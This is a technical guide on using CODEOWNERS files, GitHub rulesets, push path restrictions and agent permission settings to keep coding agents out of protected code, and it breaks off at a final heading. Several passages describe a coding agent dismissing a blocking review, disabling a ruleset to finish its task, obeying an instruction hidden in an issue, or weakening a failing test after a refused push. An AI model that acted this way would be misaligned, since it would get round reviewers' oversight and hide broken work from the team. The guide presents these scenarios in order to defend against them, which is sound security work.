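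The second setting requires someone other than the person who made the most recent push to approve it. Earlier approvals stay valid, so the ten owners don't all have to approve again. GitHub presents this as a compromise for complicated pull requests, and recommends dismissing stale approvals for teams worried that someone might add unapproved code to an approved pull request.

The compromise has a serious weakness for protected paths because the person who approves the latest push doesn't have to own the files it changed. After the agent's second commit, the web developer could approve the latest push, and the identity team's earlier approval would still meet the owner requirement, even though no one who knows the login code had seen the final version. The setting also works less well if the agent pushes from its own account, since the developer directing it probably counts as someone other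 than the pusher.

The shop should turn on dismissal of stale approvals for `main`, since most of its pull requests touch few protected paths. It can reduce repeat reviews by asking agents to finish their corrections before the owners review, and by keeping unrelated changes out of pull requests that touch `auth/`.

### Who can dismiss a review

A reviewer can also request changes, which blocks the merge until that reviewer approves. If the reviewer is unavailable, anyone with write access can dismiss the review to remove the block. This keeps a pull request from waiting on an absent reviewer, but it also lets an author dismiss an objection they disagree with.

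Owner approval only partly prevents this. Suppose two engineers on the identity team review the same pull request. One approves after a quick look, and the other finds a flaw and requests changes. The approval meets the owner requirement, so if the author dismisses the other review, the pull request can merge with the flaw. An agent with write access might be able to dismiss the review through GitHub's API if told to get the pull request merged.

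Since July 2026, teams have been able to use a repository's ruleset to restrict who can dismiss reviews. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* explains that an administrator can choose which users, teams and apps have this permission. The older branch protection rules had a similar option. The shop could give the permission to two or three senior engineers and leave every agent's account off the list. At least one of those engineers needs to be available on a normal working day, or an absent reviewer will hold up urgent fixes.

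### Giving the CODEOWNERS file an owner

If the CODEOWNERS file itself has no owner, a colleague from any team can approve an agent's pull request that deletes the `/auth/` line. The agent's next pull request can then change the login code without the identity team's approval.

The agent can't avoid the identity team's review by deleting the team's line in CODEOWNERS and editing the login code in the same pull request. GitHub uses the version of the file on the base branch, so the copy on `main` still names the identity team, and the team must still approve the change.

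The same rule delays new protection. Suppose an agent builds a refunds feature in a new `refunds/` folder and, in the same pull request, adds a line that makes the payments team the folder's owner. The line isn't on `main` yet, so it doesn't apply, and the first version of the refund code can merge without the payments team's approval. The shop should first merge the ownership line in a separate pull request, then let the agent open the one with the code.

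To protect the file, GitHub recommends keeping it in `.github/` and naming an owner for either the file or the whole folder. The shop's infrastructure team already looks after that folder, so one line covers both the file and the workflows:

```
/.github/   @shop/infrastructure
```

This line should come last. If a line for `*.yml` came after it, the workflow files would go to whoever owned that pattern.

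The location matters because GitHub looks in `.github/` first. If the shop kept its CODEOWNERS file in the top folder and protected only that copy, an agent following common practice might create a second one in `.github/`. Nobody would own the new file, so it could merge on an ordinary approval, and GitHub would then ignore the protected copy.

Assigning an owner to the CODEOWNERS file protects it only if that owner reviews edits carefully. One infrastructure engineer can approve a colleague's edit that removes the identity team from `/auth/`, and the identity team won't get a review request, because it doesn't own the CODEOWNERS file. Adding the identity team to the `/.github/` line would notify both teams of every edit to the file, but then either team could approve workflow changes without the other. For the few paths where this matters most, the shop can put the review requirement in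 a ruleset, which a pull request can't edit.

The shop also planned to block agents from changing this file. An owner is still useful, because the people who can edit it make mistakes too.

### How GitLab requires several groups

GitLab, another code-hosting platform, also has CODEOWNERS files and also uses the last matching line, but it lets a team divide the file into sections. GitLab works out the owners separately for each section and requires approval from every section that matches. The hotel site's file could look like this:

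```
[General]
*            @hotel/dev

[Security]
/src/auth/   @hotel/security

[Data]
*.sql        @hotel/data
```

A merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request) that changes `src/auth/schema.sql` now needs three approvals, one from each group, because the file matches one line in each section. The order of the sections doesn't matter, because a line can override only earlier lines in its own section. GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration* gives a similar example, in which a text file in a database folder needs approval from a general group, a documentation group and a database group.

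The site's maintainers may not want to require the developers' approval as well. Adding more specific lines under `[Security]` won't remove that requirement, since they don't affect `[General]`. One solution is to put a caret before the heading, as in `^[General]`, which makes the section optional. GitLab still displays its owners on the merge request but doesn't require their approval. But this applies to every file in the section, so a change to a page template wouldn't need an owner's approval either.

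Excluding the paths that other sections cover is more precise:

```
[General]
*            @hotel/dev
!/src/auth/
!*.sql
```

GitLab's *Syntax of CODEOWNERS file* explains that an exclusion applies only within its section, so the security and data groups keep their requirements. A later line in the same section can't bring an excluded file back. The documentation suggests exclusions for files that automated tools update, such as lockfiles. A team that relies on owners to review new dependencies would need another check before excluding lockfiles.

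A number after a heading sets how many approvals the section needs. With `[Security][2]`, two members of the security group must approve each change to the login code. On GitHub, the equivalent requirement goes in a ruleset.

GitLab keeps the whole policy in one file, where developers can read it next to the code and see its history, but a small edit can weaken it. Adding a caret before `[Security]` makes the security group's approval optional everywhere, and a busy reviewer could easily miss one character in an agent's diff. The file therefore needs an owner on GitLab too, preferably in a separate section so that lines elsewhere can't override it. A team that uses both platforms should also check the file's location, because GitLab looks in the top folder first, then `docs/`, then `.gitlab/`.

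On GitLab, as on GitHub, the file doesn't block merges on its own. Code Owners requires a paid Premium or Ultimate plan, and the team has to protect the target branch and turn on Code Owner approval for it. Even then, accounts allowed to push directly to the protected branch can skip the merge request and all its approvals. GitLab's *Code Owners* notes that teams often give automation accounts this permission. If a coding agent uses one of those accounts, it can change `src/auth/schema.sql` on `main` without approval from any of the three groups.

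## Requiring approval from named teams by path

On the hotel booking site, `src/auth/schema.sql` concerns both the security team and the data team, but the CODEOWNERS file can require approval from only one of them. GitHub's required reviewer rule can require both. The rule is part of a ruleset, so it is stored in GitHub's settings, not in the repository's files. It lists teams, the paths each must review, and how many approvals each must give.

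GitHub released the rule as a preview in November 2025 and made it generally available on 17 February 2026. Companies that run GitHub on their own servers got it in September 2026 with Enterprise Server 3.22 (GitHub, 2026).

### Teams, approvals and patterns

A rule can name up to 15 teams and require zero to ten approvals from each. The choice of number matters for login code, because a CODEOWNERS file can't require more than one approval from a team. In the forum thread *Allow only specific people or team to approve a PR*, the user mantzas wanted at least three members of the owning team to approve each change, but was told that code owners could guarantee only one approval.

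If the number of required approvals is zero, GitHub adds the team to the pull request but doesn't wait for its approval. The hotel site could use this setting to tell its support team about changes to the login page before guests call about them.

Each team has its own list of file patterns. According to GitHub, the list has the same format as a `.gitignore` file and, unlike a CODEOWNERS file, it accepts exclusions that start with an exclamation mark. The security team's list could leave out the translated login messages:

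```
src/auth/**/*
!src/auth/translations/**/*
```

The order matters because the broader pattern would match the translations again if it came after the exclusion. An exclusion affects only the team whose list contains it, so the data team would still review an SQL file in the translations folder.

GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about the pattern format. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*, the reference for programs that change these settings, describes the patterns as fnmatch, which has a different syntax from `.gitignore`. In a `.gitignore` file, `*.sql` matches SQL files in every folder, but in GitHub's version of fnmatch an asterisk doesn't match a slash, so the pattern would cover only the top folder and miss `src/auth/schema.sql`. The pattern `**/*.sql` is safer because it should match SQL files at any depth in both formats.

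### Which branches and repositories a ruleset covers

A ruleset applies to the branches an administrator selects by name or pattern. The hotel site's ruleset can cover `main` and every branch whose name starts with `releases/`. It requires approval from the same teams on all of them, even if an old release branch has an outdated CODEOWNERS file.

An administrator can create a ruleset for one repository, for several repositories in an organisation, or for a whole enterprise. A company with thirty repositories could require its security team's approval for login code in all of them without editing thirty CODEOWNERS files. But the team needs write access to each repository, as code owners do. If the security team has only read access to one of them, its members can't satisfy the rule there, and pull requests that change login code will presumably stay blocked until someone grants the team write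 access.

Several rulesets can apply to the same branch, and GitHub's *About rulesets* explains that none has priority over another. GitHub combines their rules, and if two rulesets set the same rule differently, it applies the stricter version. In GitHub's example, one set of rules requires three reviews and signed commits, and another requires two reviews and a linear history, so the branch needs three reviews, signed commits and a linear history. The older branch protection rules combine with rulesets in the same way.

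Adding a ruleset can't weaken an existing one. By contrast, only the last matching line in a CODEOWNERS file applies, so a new line at the bottom can remove an owner. GitHub doesn't specify how it combines two lists of required teams. If one ruleset requires two security approvals and another requires one data approval, both requirements should apply, but a team that depends on this should test it on a harmless pull request.

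### The rule for the login table

The hotel site already has a general ruleset for `main` that requires a pull request, one approval and approval from code owners. It can add a second ruleset that requires two security approvals for login code and one data approval for SQL:

```json
{
  "name": "Login code and SQL",
  "target": "branch",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "bypass_actors": [],
  "conditions": {
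    "ref_name": {
      "include": ["refs/heads/main", "refs/heads/releases/**/*"],
      "exclude": []
    }
  },
  "rules": [
    {
      "type": "pull_request",
      "parameters": {
        "required_approving_review_count": 0,
        "require_code_owner_review": false,
        "require_last_push_approval": false,
        "required_review_thread_resolution": false,
        "dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push": true,
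        "required_reviewers": [
          {
            "reviewer": { "type": "Team", "id": 101 },
            "file_patterns": ["src/auth/**/*"],
            "minimum_approvals": 2
          },
          {
            "reviewer": { "type": "Team", "id": 102 },
            "file_patterns": ["**/*.sql"],
            "minimum_approvals": 1
          }
        ]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Team 101 is security and team 102 is data. These numbers are invented, and the site would replace them with its teams' GitHub IDs. The zero and the `false` next to the code owner setting don't weaken the protection on `main`, because the general ruleset has stricter values for both and GitHub applies the stricter ones.

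An administrator can import this as a JSON file, send it to GitHub's API, or enter the same choices on the repository's settings page, under "Rules" and then "Rulesets". A new ruleset created on that page starts as "Disabled" and has no effect until the administrator changes its status to "Active".

### Three pull requests

The first pull request is the agent's edit to `src/auth/schema.sql`, which lets a session's expiry date be empty. The file matches both teams' patterns. A data engineer approves the pull request. If one CODEOWNERS line listed both teams, it could now merge, but under these rules it still needs two approvals from the security team. A security engineer asks what the login code does with an empty date, and the agent pushes a fix to `src/auth/login.py`. The ruleset dismisses stale approvals, so the pull request merges only after the data engineer approves it again and two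 members of the security team approve it.

In the second pull request, an agent corrects a report on room occupancy by editing `reports/occupancy.sql` and `web/occupancy.html`. The SQL file needs one approval from the data team, and the security team gets no request. The HTML template matches neither team's patterns, but the CODEOWNERS file assigns it to the developers, so the general ruleset also requires one of them to approve.

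In the third case, a security engineer assigns an issue to Copilot, which then edits `src/auth/login.py`. That engineer's own approval doesn't count, so two other security engineers have to approve the change. A security team of two could never merge a change that one of its members requested this way, and a team of three could merge it only when both other members were available.

If another company's agent wrote the change, the engineer who requested it might be able to give one of the two approvals, but a different member of the security team would still have to give the other. Copilot isn't a member of the team, so its approval presumably can't replace either one, even where an administrator lets it count toward the general number of required approvals.

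An engineer who belongs to both the security and data teams is a possible weak point. One approval from that person would probably count for both teams, so two people could approve a change to the login table where the site expected three. Keeping the teams' memberships separate avoids this.

### What the bypass list exempts

GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* says a ruleset's bypass list can include roles, teams, apps and Dependabot (GitHub's tool for updating dependencies). Roles need the most care, because adding the write role would let everyone who can merge skip the rule, including any agent with write access. Until May 2026, an administrator who wanted to exempt one person had to create a team or role for them. Rulesets for a single repository can now include individual accounts on their bypass lists, according to GitHub's *Repository rulesets user bypass and branch renaming*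 (2026).

An entry set to "Always allow" lets the account push straight to the protected branch. With "For pull requests only", the account must open a pull request but can merge it without the required approvals, which leaves a record of what changed. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced a third setting, "Exempt". GitHub silently skips the rules for an exempt account, whereas an ordinary bypass requires a deliberate action and shows up prominently in the audit log. GitHub suggests this setting for trusted automation that makes many changes, such as a bot that moves repositories. A coding agent also makes many changes, but exempting it would make it hard to tell which of them went in without review.

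A bypass applies to the account that pushes or merges a change, no matter who wrote the change. If the hotel site puts a lead developer on the bypass list, that developer can merge an agent's edit to the login code without the security team's approval. An agent running under the developer's account can do the same if its instructions or its own attempts to finish the task lead it to merge the edit.

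The bypass list also applies to the whole ruleset. In the configuration above, `bypass_actors` is at the same level as `rules`, so you can't exempt an account from one rule and keep it bound by the others. In November 2025, for example, Copilot couldn't sign its commits, so a rule that required signed commits blocked it from the repository. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) offered the bypass list as the solution. If a team kept the signing rule and the required reviewers in one ruleset, adding Copilot to the list would have exempted it from both. A human merging Copilot's work would still have needed the reviewers' approval, but the ruleset would no longer have restricted Copilot's own account.

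Copilot now signs its commits, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Teams that exempted it because its commits were unsigned can remove the exemption, though they may not notice that it is out of date.

The way around the problem is to put rules in the same ruleset only if the same accounts should be able to skip them. GitHub (2023) presented this as an advantage of rulesets from the start, with the example of administrators who can skip the pull request but still have to pass a security scan. The hotel site could use three:

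| Ruleset | What it requires | Bypass list |
|---|---|---|
| Commit format | signed commits, a ticket number in each message | the release bot |
| General review | a pull request, one approval, owner approval | the on-call lead, for pull requests only |
| Login code and SQL | two security approvals, one data approval | nobody |

If a page template breaks at night, the on-call lead can merge an agent's fix alone, but a fix that touches `src/auth/` still needs approval from two security engineers. The third ruleset sets the general number of approvals to zero so that the lead can merge the template fix. If it also required one approval, it would block the merge even after the lead bypassed that requirement in the second ruleset.

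If the login page fails at three in the morning, an empty bypass list can delay the fix until a required reviewer is available. An administrator could disable the ruleset, but that would remove the protection from every other pull request until someone turned it back on. Adding two senior security engineers to the bypass list, for pull requests only, is a smaller exception, though either of them could then also merge without the required approval on an ordinary day.

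### How the rule differs from a CODEOWNERS file

| | CODEOWNERS file | Required reviewer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | anyone who can get a pull request merged | people with admin access or permission to edit rules |
| Who it can name | people and teams | teams only |
| Two teams for one file | either can approve | each must give its own approvals |
| Approvals from one team | one | up to ten |
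| Several matching patterns | the last line decides | every matching team applies |
| Review requests without a requirement | yes | yes, for teams set to zero |

GitHub recommends using both CODEOWNERS and rulesets, and describes CODEOWNERS as the better way to manage ownership, name individuals and request optional reviews. A ruleset can make much the same optional request if a team's required approvals are set to zero, so the ruleset's limit of 15 teams is a better reason to keep the CODEOWNERS file. A company with sixty teams can name them all in CODEOWNERS and use the ruleset only for the few whose approval is essential.

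The first row of the table matters most for coding agents. If an agent's pull request removes the security team's line from the CODEOWNERS file and a colleague approves it, the agent's next change to `src/auth/login.py` still needs approval from two security engineers, because no pull request in the repository can edit the required reviewer rule.

That protection depends on what the agent's account can do. Creating a ruleset through the API requires a token with write permission for "Administration", which an agent that edits code doesn't need. But an agent running with an administrator's login could disable the ruleset with one request, perhaps because the blocked merge was all that kept it from finishing its task.

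Moving the ruleset up to the organisation helps here. GitHub's *Managing rulesets for a repository* notes that nobody can edit an organisation's ruleset from the repository's own settings, so admin access to one repository isn't enough to change it. Since May 2026 repository administrators have been able to rename a branch that an organisation's ruleset covers, but only if every rule that applied to the old name also applies to the new one, so they can't avoid the rules by renaming it. The site may have to keep the useful restriction on who can dismiss reviews in a repository-level ruleset, which will combine with the organisation's, because GitHub has announced that restriction only for repository-level rulesets.

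Some companies write their settings as code. Pulumi's *RepositoryRuleset* (2026) documents a tool that creates a ruleset, including its bypass list, from a definition in a file, and removes the ruleset when someone removes the definition and applies the change. If an automatic process applies each merged change, an agent can once again alter the ruleset by pull request. The repository that holds those definitions then needs protection at least as strict as the login code's, preferably from a ruleset that an administrator maintains by hand.

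Anyone with read access to a repository, including an agent, can see its active rulesets by adding `/rules` to its web address or using the API, even without permission to change them. A developer could tell an agent to check the rulesets before it starts and to put any edits under `src/auth/` in a separate pull request, so that the rest of its work wouldn't have to wait for the security team's approval.

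### Limits that remain

Users reported problems with the rule during the preview in *Preview Feedback*, a discussion thread on GitHub. GitHub has since fixed some of them, but its current documentation doesn't make clear whether the others are fixed.

| Reported during the preview | Position now |
|---|---|
| Exclusions with `!` didn't work | fixed for the general release |
| A user asked whether the API would support the rule | the API includes it |
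| No way to accept approval from either of two teams | remains, since each entry takes one team |
| At most 15 patterns for each team | unclear, as the documentation gives no number |
| Teams inside other teams were missing from the menu | unclear, though GitHub now says any team in scope is available |
| A repository's ruleset offered only teams with direct access to it | unclear, for the same reason |
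| Nothing on the pull request showed that the team's review was missing | unclear for this rule, though the merge box generally shows rules that block a merge |

The limitation most likely to affect a design is that the required reviewer rule has no either-or option for teams. If either the web team or the mobile team may approve changes to a shared login form, for example, the rule can require approval from both teams or from one particular team, but it can't accept whichever approves first. A CODEOWNERS line that lists both teams accepts approval from either, so the site can leave such paths to that file. It could also create a joint team for the rule, but it would then have another membership list to maintain.

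The limit of 15 patterns affects large repositories. One user in the thread had 26 for a single team and asked GitHub to raise the limit. Broader folder patterns with a few exclusions may bring the number down. If they don't, the sensitive code is probably scattered, and moving it into fewer folders would have benefits beyond simplifying this rule.

The rule can't name an individual as a required approver. If only one engineer understands the payment code, the company has to create a one-person team, and that team still has nobody to approve the engineer's own changes. Repositories under a personal account can't use the rule, because they have no teams.

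Other merge tools may also need an update. Mergify is a service that merges pull requests automatically. Its *Honor GitHub ruleset required reviewers* describes a change that makes the service wait for the approvals a ruleset requires, including those that apply only to certain files. A company that uses such a service should check that the service supports the rule and that nobody has put the service's account on the bypass list to get its merges through.

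## Blocking agent changes to a path outright

Owner approval and the required reviewer rule act at the merge, when the agent's change is already on GitHub. A push ruleset with the "Restrict file paths" rule acts earlier, making GitHub reject any push whose commits change a listed path.

### Setting up a path restriction

The online shop wants to keep agents out of its workflow files, its CODEOWNERS file and its agent instructions. Its ruleset could look like this, adapted from an example that ghsioux (2025), in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets*, published for workflow files:

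```json
{
  "name": "Workflows, owners and agent instructions",
  "target": "push",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "conditions": null,
  "rules": [
    {
      "type": "file_path_restriction",
      "parameters": {
        "restricted_file_paths": [
          ".github/workflows/**/*",
          ".github/CODEOWNERS",
          "AGENTS.md"
        ]
      }
    }
  ],
  "bypass_actors": [
    { "actor_id": 201, "actor_type": "Team", "bypass_mode": "always" }
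  ]
}
```

Team 201 (also an invented number) is the infrastructure team, whose members can still push changes to these files. The ruleset doesn't list any branches because GitHub applies push rules to every push to the repository.

The patterns use GitHub's version of fnmatch, so `infra/*` would cover `infra/main.tf` but not `infra/prod/network.tf`. A rule for a whole folder should end in `/**/*`. The `AGENTS.md` entry covers only the file in the top folder, so a project with others in subfolders can use `**/AGENTS.md`.

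According to GitHub, a restriction can have up to 200 entries of up to 200 characters each. That is plenty for folder patterns, which take one entry each, but a script that lists every sensitive file by name could exceed the entry limit.

A team that needed one exception to a broad pattern used to have to relax the rule for everyone or enforce it outside GitHub. GitHub's *Push rules in rulesets now support path exceptions* (2026) announced a preview of "Allowed exceptions", a setting that lists paths the rule should skip. The shop could restrict all of `.github/` and exempt the folder with its issue templates. The exemption applies to a path, so it lets both people and agents change files there.

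GitHub checks the commits in a push, not only the final state of the files. If an agent edits `test.yml` in one commit and restores it in the next, GitHub should still reject the push because the first commit changes a restricted path. The diff at merge would not show the edit, because the two commits cancel out.

### Which repositories and forks it covers

Push rulesets work only in private and internal repositories (everyone in a company can read an internal repository). GitHub's *Push Rules are now generally available, and updates to custom properties* (2024) announced them for private repositories on the Team plan. Internal repositories, and rules that cover a whole organisation, need Enterprise Cloud. In GitHub's discussion *Push rule private beta!*, a tester found that an organisation's rule applied only partly to a public repository. A team with public code should rely on a merge rule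 instead.

The restriction also covers the repository's entire fork network, including forks of forks. If a developer forks the shop's repository and sets an agent to work in the fork, GitHub rejects workflow edits there too. Even the fork's owner can't bypass the rule unless they can bypass it in the original repository. Covering forks closes a gap that a branch rule on `main` leaves open, but it also prevents anyone outside the infrastructure team from experimenting with workflows in their own forks.

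### What nobody can review

When a merge rule holds up an agent's edit, the owner can still read it on the pull request, ask about it, or take one good line and discard the rest. A rejected push leaves nothing on GitHub to read, so if the shop's agent has worked out why the slow test fails, the infrastructure team won't learn that unless someone tells them.

A path restriction rejects the push itself, which keeps a file with a password in it, for example, out of the repository. Enterprise customers can also set rules for commit messages and authors' email addresses. If a commit breaks one of those rules, GitHub refuses to update the branch, but the commit still enters the repository, where people can find it.

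GitHub has a partial remedy called delegated bypass, which *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* describes as control over which blocked pushes should be allowed. A developer whose push is blocked can request an exception, and a reviewer decides whether to grant it. But a user replying in queenofcorgis's forum thread *Push rule delegated bypass and custom property regex support are generally available* called these requests "close to useless" for protecting workflows, because the approver couldn't see the blocked changes. If that is still true, the shop shouldn't approve requests for workflow files this way, because a workflow that runs on push would start as soon as the reviewer agreed, before anyone had read it.

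### Binding agents but not people

The restriction in the ruleset above applies to everyone outside the infrastructure team, so a web developer who tries to fix a typo in `AGENTS.md` is blocked just as an agent is. GitHub's rule has no setting for agents because GitHub can identify the account that pushed a commit but not whether a person typed it. A team that wants to block only agents has three methods, each of which relies on some other way to tell agents from people.

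The simplest way to block only agents is to put every human team on the rule's bypass list. The rule then applies to everyone else, which should be just the agents. This works if each agent has an account outside the listed teams and somebody keeps the list complete. When the shop forms a new mobile team, its members can't edit the restricted files until an administrator adds the team to the list. Listing a role such as "write" would avoid this problem, but it would also exempt the agents, since they need write access to push.

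This method requires a separate account for each agent. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already has one. GitHub records Copilot as the author of its commits and the developer who assigned the task as co-author. The commits are also signed, which is good evidence that Copilot made them. Copilot can push to only one branch, and GitHub says it is subject to rulesets "just like human developers". For other agents, a team can create a bot account or a GitHub App with write access to the repository but no administrative rights. This works only if the agent can't also use the developer's login. OWASP recommends giving agents short-lived credentials limited to the current task instead of the developer's own.

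Copilot's scheduled automations are an exception. GitHub attributes the code they push and the pull requests they open to the person who created the automation, so a bypass list that exempts that person might also exempt the automation. Before relying on the list, the shop should test this by having an automation attempt a harmless edit to a restricted file.

The third method leaves pushes alone and blocks the merge. A required check is a test that must pass before GitHub allows a merge, and the shop can write one that fails when an agent's pull request touches a listed path:

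```bash
set -eu
blocked='^(\.github/workflows/|\.github/CODEOWNERS$|AGENTS\.md$)'
files=$(git diff --name-only --no-renames "$BASE_SHA...$HEAD_SHA")

if [ "$PR_AUTHOR" = "shop-agent[bot]" ] && grep -Eq "$blocked" <<< "$files"
then
  echo "Agents can't change these files. Ask @shop/infrastructure."
  exit 1
fi
```

The three variables in capitals come from the pull request. The `--no-renames` option makes Git list a moved file under both its old and new paths, so the check detects files moved out of a protected folder.

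This check works in public repositories, applies only to the named agent, and leaves the edit where people can read it. It can't stop a workflow that runs on push, because that workflow will already have run. The script also has to be out of the agent's reach, because a pull request can change a script in the same repository. GitHub's enterprise version lets an organisation keep a required workflow in a different repository and run it on every pull request. GitHub ignores path filters in such a workflow, so the script has to find the changed files itself, as this one does. The rule that requires the workflow also blocks direct pushes, so it should target `main` and other branches that change only through pull requests.

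The check's result also needs protection, because any person or integration with write access can set the state of any check in a repository. An administrator should therefore choose a specific app as the expected source. GitHub will then refuse the merge if the result comes from anywhere else.

By default, GitHub runs no workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access approves the run. The check may show as waiting until then, which delays the merge but doesn't weaken the rule.

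| Method | What it depends on | If the agent uses a developer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams on the bypass list | a complete list, and agent accounts outside it | the exemption covers the agent too |
| Separate agent account | the agent having no other login | GitHub has no agent account to restrict |
| Required check for agents | a reliable sign that an agent wrote the change | the check treats the change as a person's |

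The last column describes a common situation. OWASP writes that many developers let agents run with the developer's full permissions and accept every action automatically. Commits from such an agent appear under the developer's name. Some agents add a line to the commit message saying that they wrote it, and a check could look for that line. But the line is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that a person wrote the commit.

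If agents work under developers' accounts, a server rule that blocks the agents also blocks the developers, so the shop's ruleset exempts one small team rather than all the human teams. Members of that team should run their own agents under a separate account, or the exemption will cover those agents too. A company with many repositories can limit the inconvenience by applying the ruleset only where agents work. GitHub suggests marking those repositories with a custom property, a label that a ruleset can use to select them.

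### Limits in the agent's own software

The program that runs the agent can refuse an edit before there is a commit to push. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads such limits from a settings file that the team can keep in the repository as `.claude/settings.json`:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": [
      "Edit(/.github/workflows/**)",
      "Edit(/.github/CODEOWNERS)"
    ],
    "ask": [
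      "Edit(/auth/**)"
    ]
  }
}
```

With these rules, Claude Code refuses to edit the workflows or the CODEOWNERS file and asks the developer before it edits login code. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then any allow rules. Anthropic says a narrower rule doesn't take precedence, so an allow rule for one workflow file can't override the deny rule for the folder. In a CODEOWNERS file, by contrast, a later line overrides an earlier one.

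Two details of the format can leave a path unprotected. Claude Code accepts a rule written as `Write(/.github/workflows/**)`, but the rule never matches anything. The correct keyword is `Edit`, which covers every tool that changes files. The leading slash is relative to where the settings are kept. In the project's settings it means the project's folder, but in a developer's personal settings the same rule would refer to a folder under `~/.claude/`.

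The deny rules cover Claude Code's editing tools and the shell commands it recognises as changing a file, but they can't cover every program an agent might start. For broader protection, Anthropic recommends turning on the sandbox, in which the operating system limits where shell commands and any processes they start can write. Claude Code adds the paths from the permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so the team doesn't need to maintain a second list.

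An agent could propose changes to a settings file in the repository, so `.claude/` belongs on the list of protected paths. A company can go further with managed settings, which an administrator installs on each machine and a developer can't override. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code permissions sandboxing* describes a managed deny rule as absolute. Administrators can also disable Claude Code's mode for skipping permission prompts, a mode Anthropic recommends only for isolated machines.

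Other agents have similar controls under different names. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) describes startup options that allow or deny particular tools in Copilot's command-line version, which suit unattended runs. OpenAI's Codex has an `approval_policy` setting, which UT Austin's lecture slides *Agent permissions* compare with Claude Code's rules. A team that uses three agents therefore has to keep three configurations consistent.

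GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub's own automation with read-only access to the repository. According to GitHub's *gh-aw*, it can run Copilot, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, among others. When the agent finishes, it submits its edits as a patch, and a separate job with write permission checks whether to apply it. The agent can't skip this check because it never has write permission.

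GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* lists the files that job protects by default, including dependency manifests and lockfiles, CODEOWNERS, agent instruction files, common documents such as `README.md`, and every top-level folder whose name starts with a dot. The default policy, `blocked`, makes the whole request fail. A team can instead choose `fallback-to-issue`, which opens an issue asking a person to apply or reject the change, or `allowed`, which removes the protection.

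A team can also turn the list around and name the only files that an agent may change:

```yaml
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    allowed-files:
      - web/**
      - tests/**
    protected-files: blocked
```

An agent with this configuration can change page templates and tests, and the job rejects changes to anything else, including ordinary source code. The two checks are independent, so a `package.json` inside `web/` would still be blocked. An allowlist suits an agent that repeats one narrow task, such as updating translations, but it would be inconvenient for general bug fixing, where nobody knows in advance which files need to change.

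GitHub's page is inconsistent about whether `fallback-to-issue` pushes the branch. A comment in the example says that it pushes the branch and then opens the issue, but the explanation further down says that it skips the push. If the branch is pushed, an edited workflow could run before anyone reads the issue. The shop should use `blocked` for workflow changes, or rely on its push ruleset to reject the branch.

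### An instruction, a permission and a server rule

If the shop wants agents to leave `.github/workflows/test.yml` alone, it could say so in `AGENTS.md`, deny the edit in the agent's settings, or restrict the path on GitHub. In a demonstration, all three would probably keep the agent from changing the file, but each would fail for different reasons.

A single mistake by the model is enough to defeat the instruction. The model may lose track of the line during a long task, decide that it doesn't apply to a one-word edit, or follow a conflicting instruction hidden in an issue it reads. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its documentation, which says that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but don't change what Claude Code allows. The instruction is still worth writing, because an agent that knows about the limit can plan around the file from the start instead of spending twenty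 minutes on an edit it can't deliver.

A permission rule in the agent's software blocks an edit even when the model attempts it, because ordinary program code checks the file's path against the list of blocked paths. The rule can fail if the developer has an old version of the settings, starts the agent in another mode, or uses a different agent that doesn't read the settings file. Nobody else on the team would notice, because the edit is blocked or allowed on that developer's machine.

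GitHub applies the server rule to every change it receives, from any tool on any machine, and an account without administrative rights can't change the settings. But the rule takes effect only when a change reaches GitHub, so an agent can still edit a `Makefile` on the developer's laptop and run it there. A sandbox gives the best assurance about what happens on the machine, as the server rule does for what enters the repository. A team that can set up only one should start with the server rule for files that affect colleagues, or with the sandbox if its agents run on machines that hold valuable passwords.

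### One refused push from start to finish

The shop's agent has fixed the blank login page and runs `git push`. Its commit contains the page template, the session check and the unrequested edit to `test.yml`.

GitHub rejects the push, and the agent sees an error in its terminal. In the forum post *Unable to Push to GitHub Due to Secret Scanning*, a user whose commits contained passwords quoted an error that begins "GH013: Repository rule violations found for refs/heads/main". A path restriction probably produces a similar message, with the agent's branch in place of `main`. The message doesn't include the reason for the rule or the name of someone to ask.

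The agent's next step depends largely on what it knows. It may push the same commit again, which fails again. It may restore `test.yml` in a new commit, but that push also fails because the earlier commit still contains the edit. A good agent rewrites its commit to leave out the workflow file, then pushes the other two changes, which GitHub accepts.

The slow test still fails, though, and the agent's task was to deliver a working fix. An agent that treats the refusal as one more obstacle may go looking for something else to change, such as the slow test itself. That would be worse than the original edit, since the team would lose the test and might not notice. The shop can reduce the risk by telling agents in advance what a refusal means:

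```
If GitHub rejects a push because of a restricted path:
- Stop trying to change that file or to get the same effect elsewhere.
- Take the file out of your commits and push the rest.
- Open an issue for @shop/infrastructure. Name the file, explain why
  you wanted to change it, and include your edit as a diff.
- Link the issue from the pull request and say what still fails.
```

This is only an instruction, so an agent may ignore it. The push rule works either way, so the worst result is that the agent handles the rejected push badly.

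Because the push was rejected, the infrastructure team learns about the proposed change from the issue. An engineer reads that `test.yml` treats a timeout in the session test as a failure, that the test takes 40 seconds on a busy machine, and that the agent's change would have made CI ignore the timeout. The engineer decides against that and raises the time limit to 90 seconds in a commit from their own account. The agent's pull request then passes, and the identity team reviews `auth/session.py` as usual. If the engineer had liked the agent's diff, they could have applied it, but they would have needed to read it as carefully as a stranger's contribution, because the bypass list lets them push it without anyone else's review.

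A limit in the agent's own software shortens this exchange. If an ask rule covers the file, Claude Code stops before the edit, and the developer can answer "No" with a comment such as "leave the workflow alone and report the slow test". Claude Code passes the comment to the agent as the reason for the refusal, and the agent continues the rest of the task. A "No" without a comment ends the agent's turn.

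GitHub runs `git push` for Copilot's cloud agent, so a refusal may look different there. In November 2025, GitHub said it automatically disables the agent in repositories whose rules it can't follow. A path restriction shouldn't trigger this, because the agent can comply by leaving the file alone, but GitHub advises checking existing rulesets for conflicts before enabling Copilot.

### When to block and when to ask an owner

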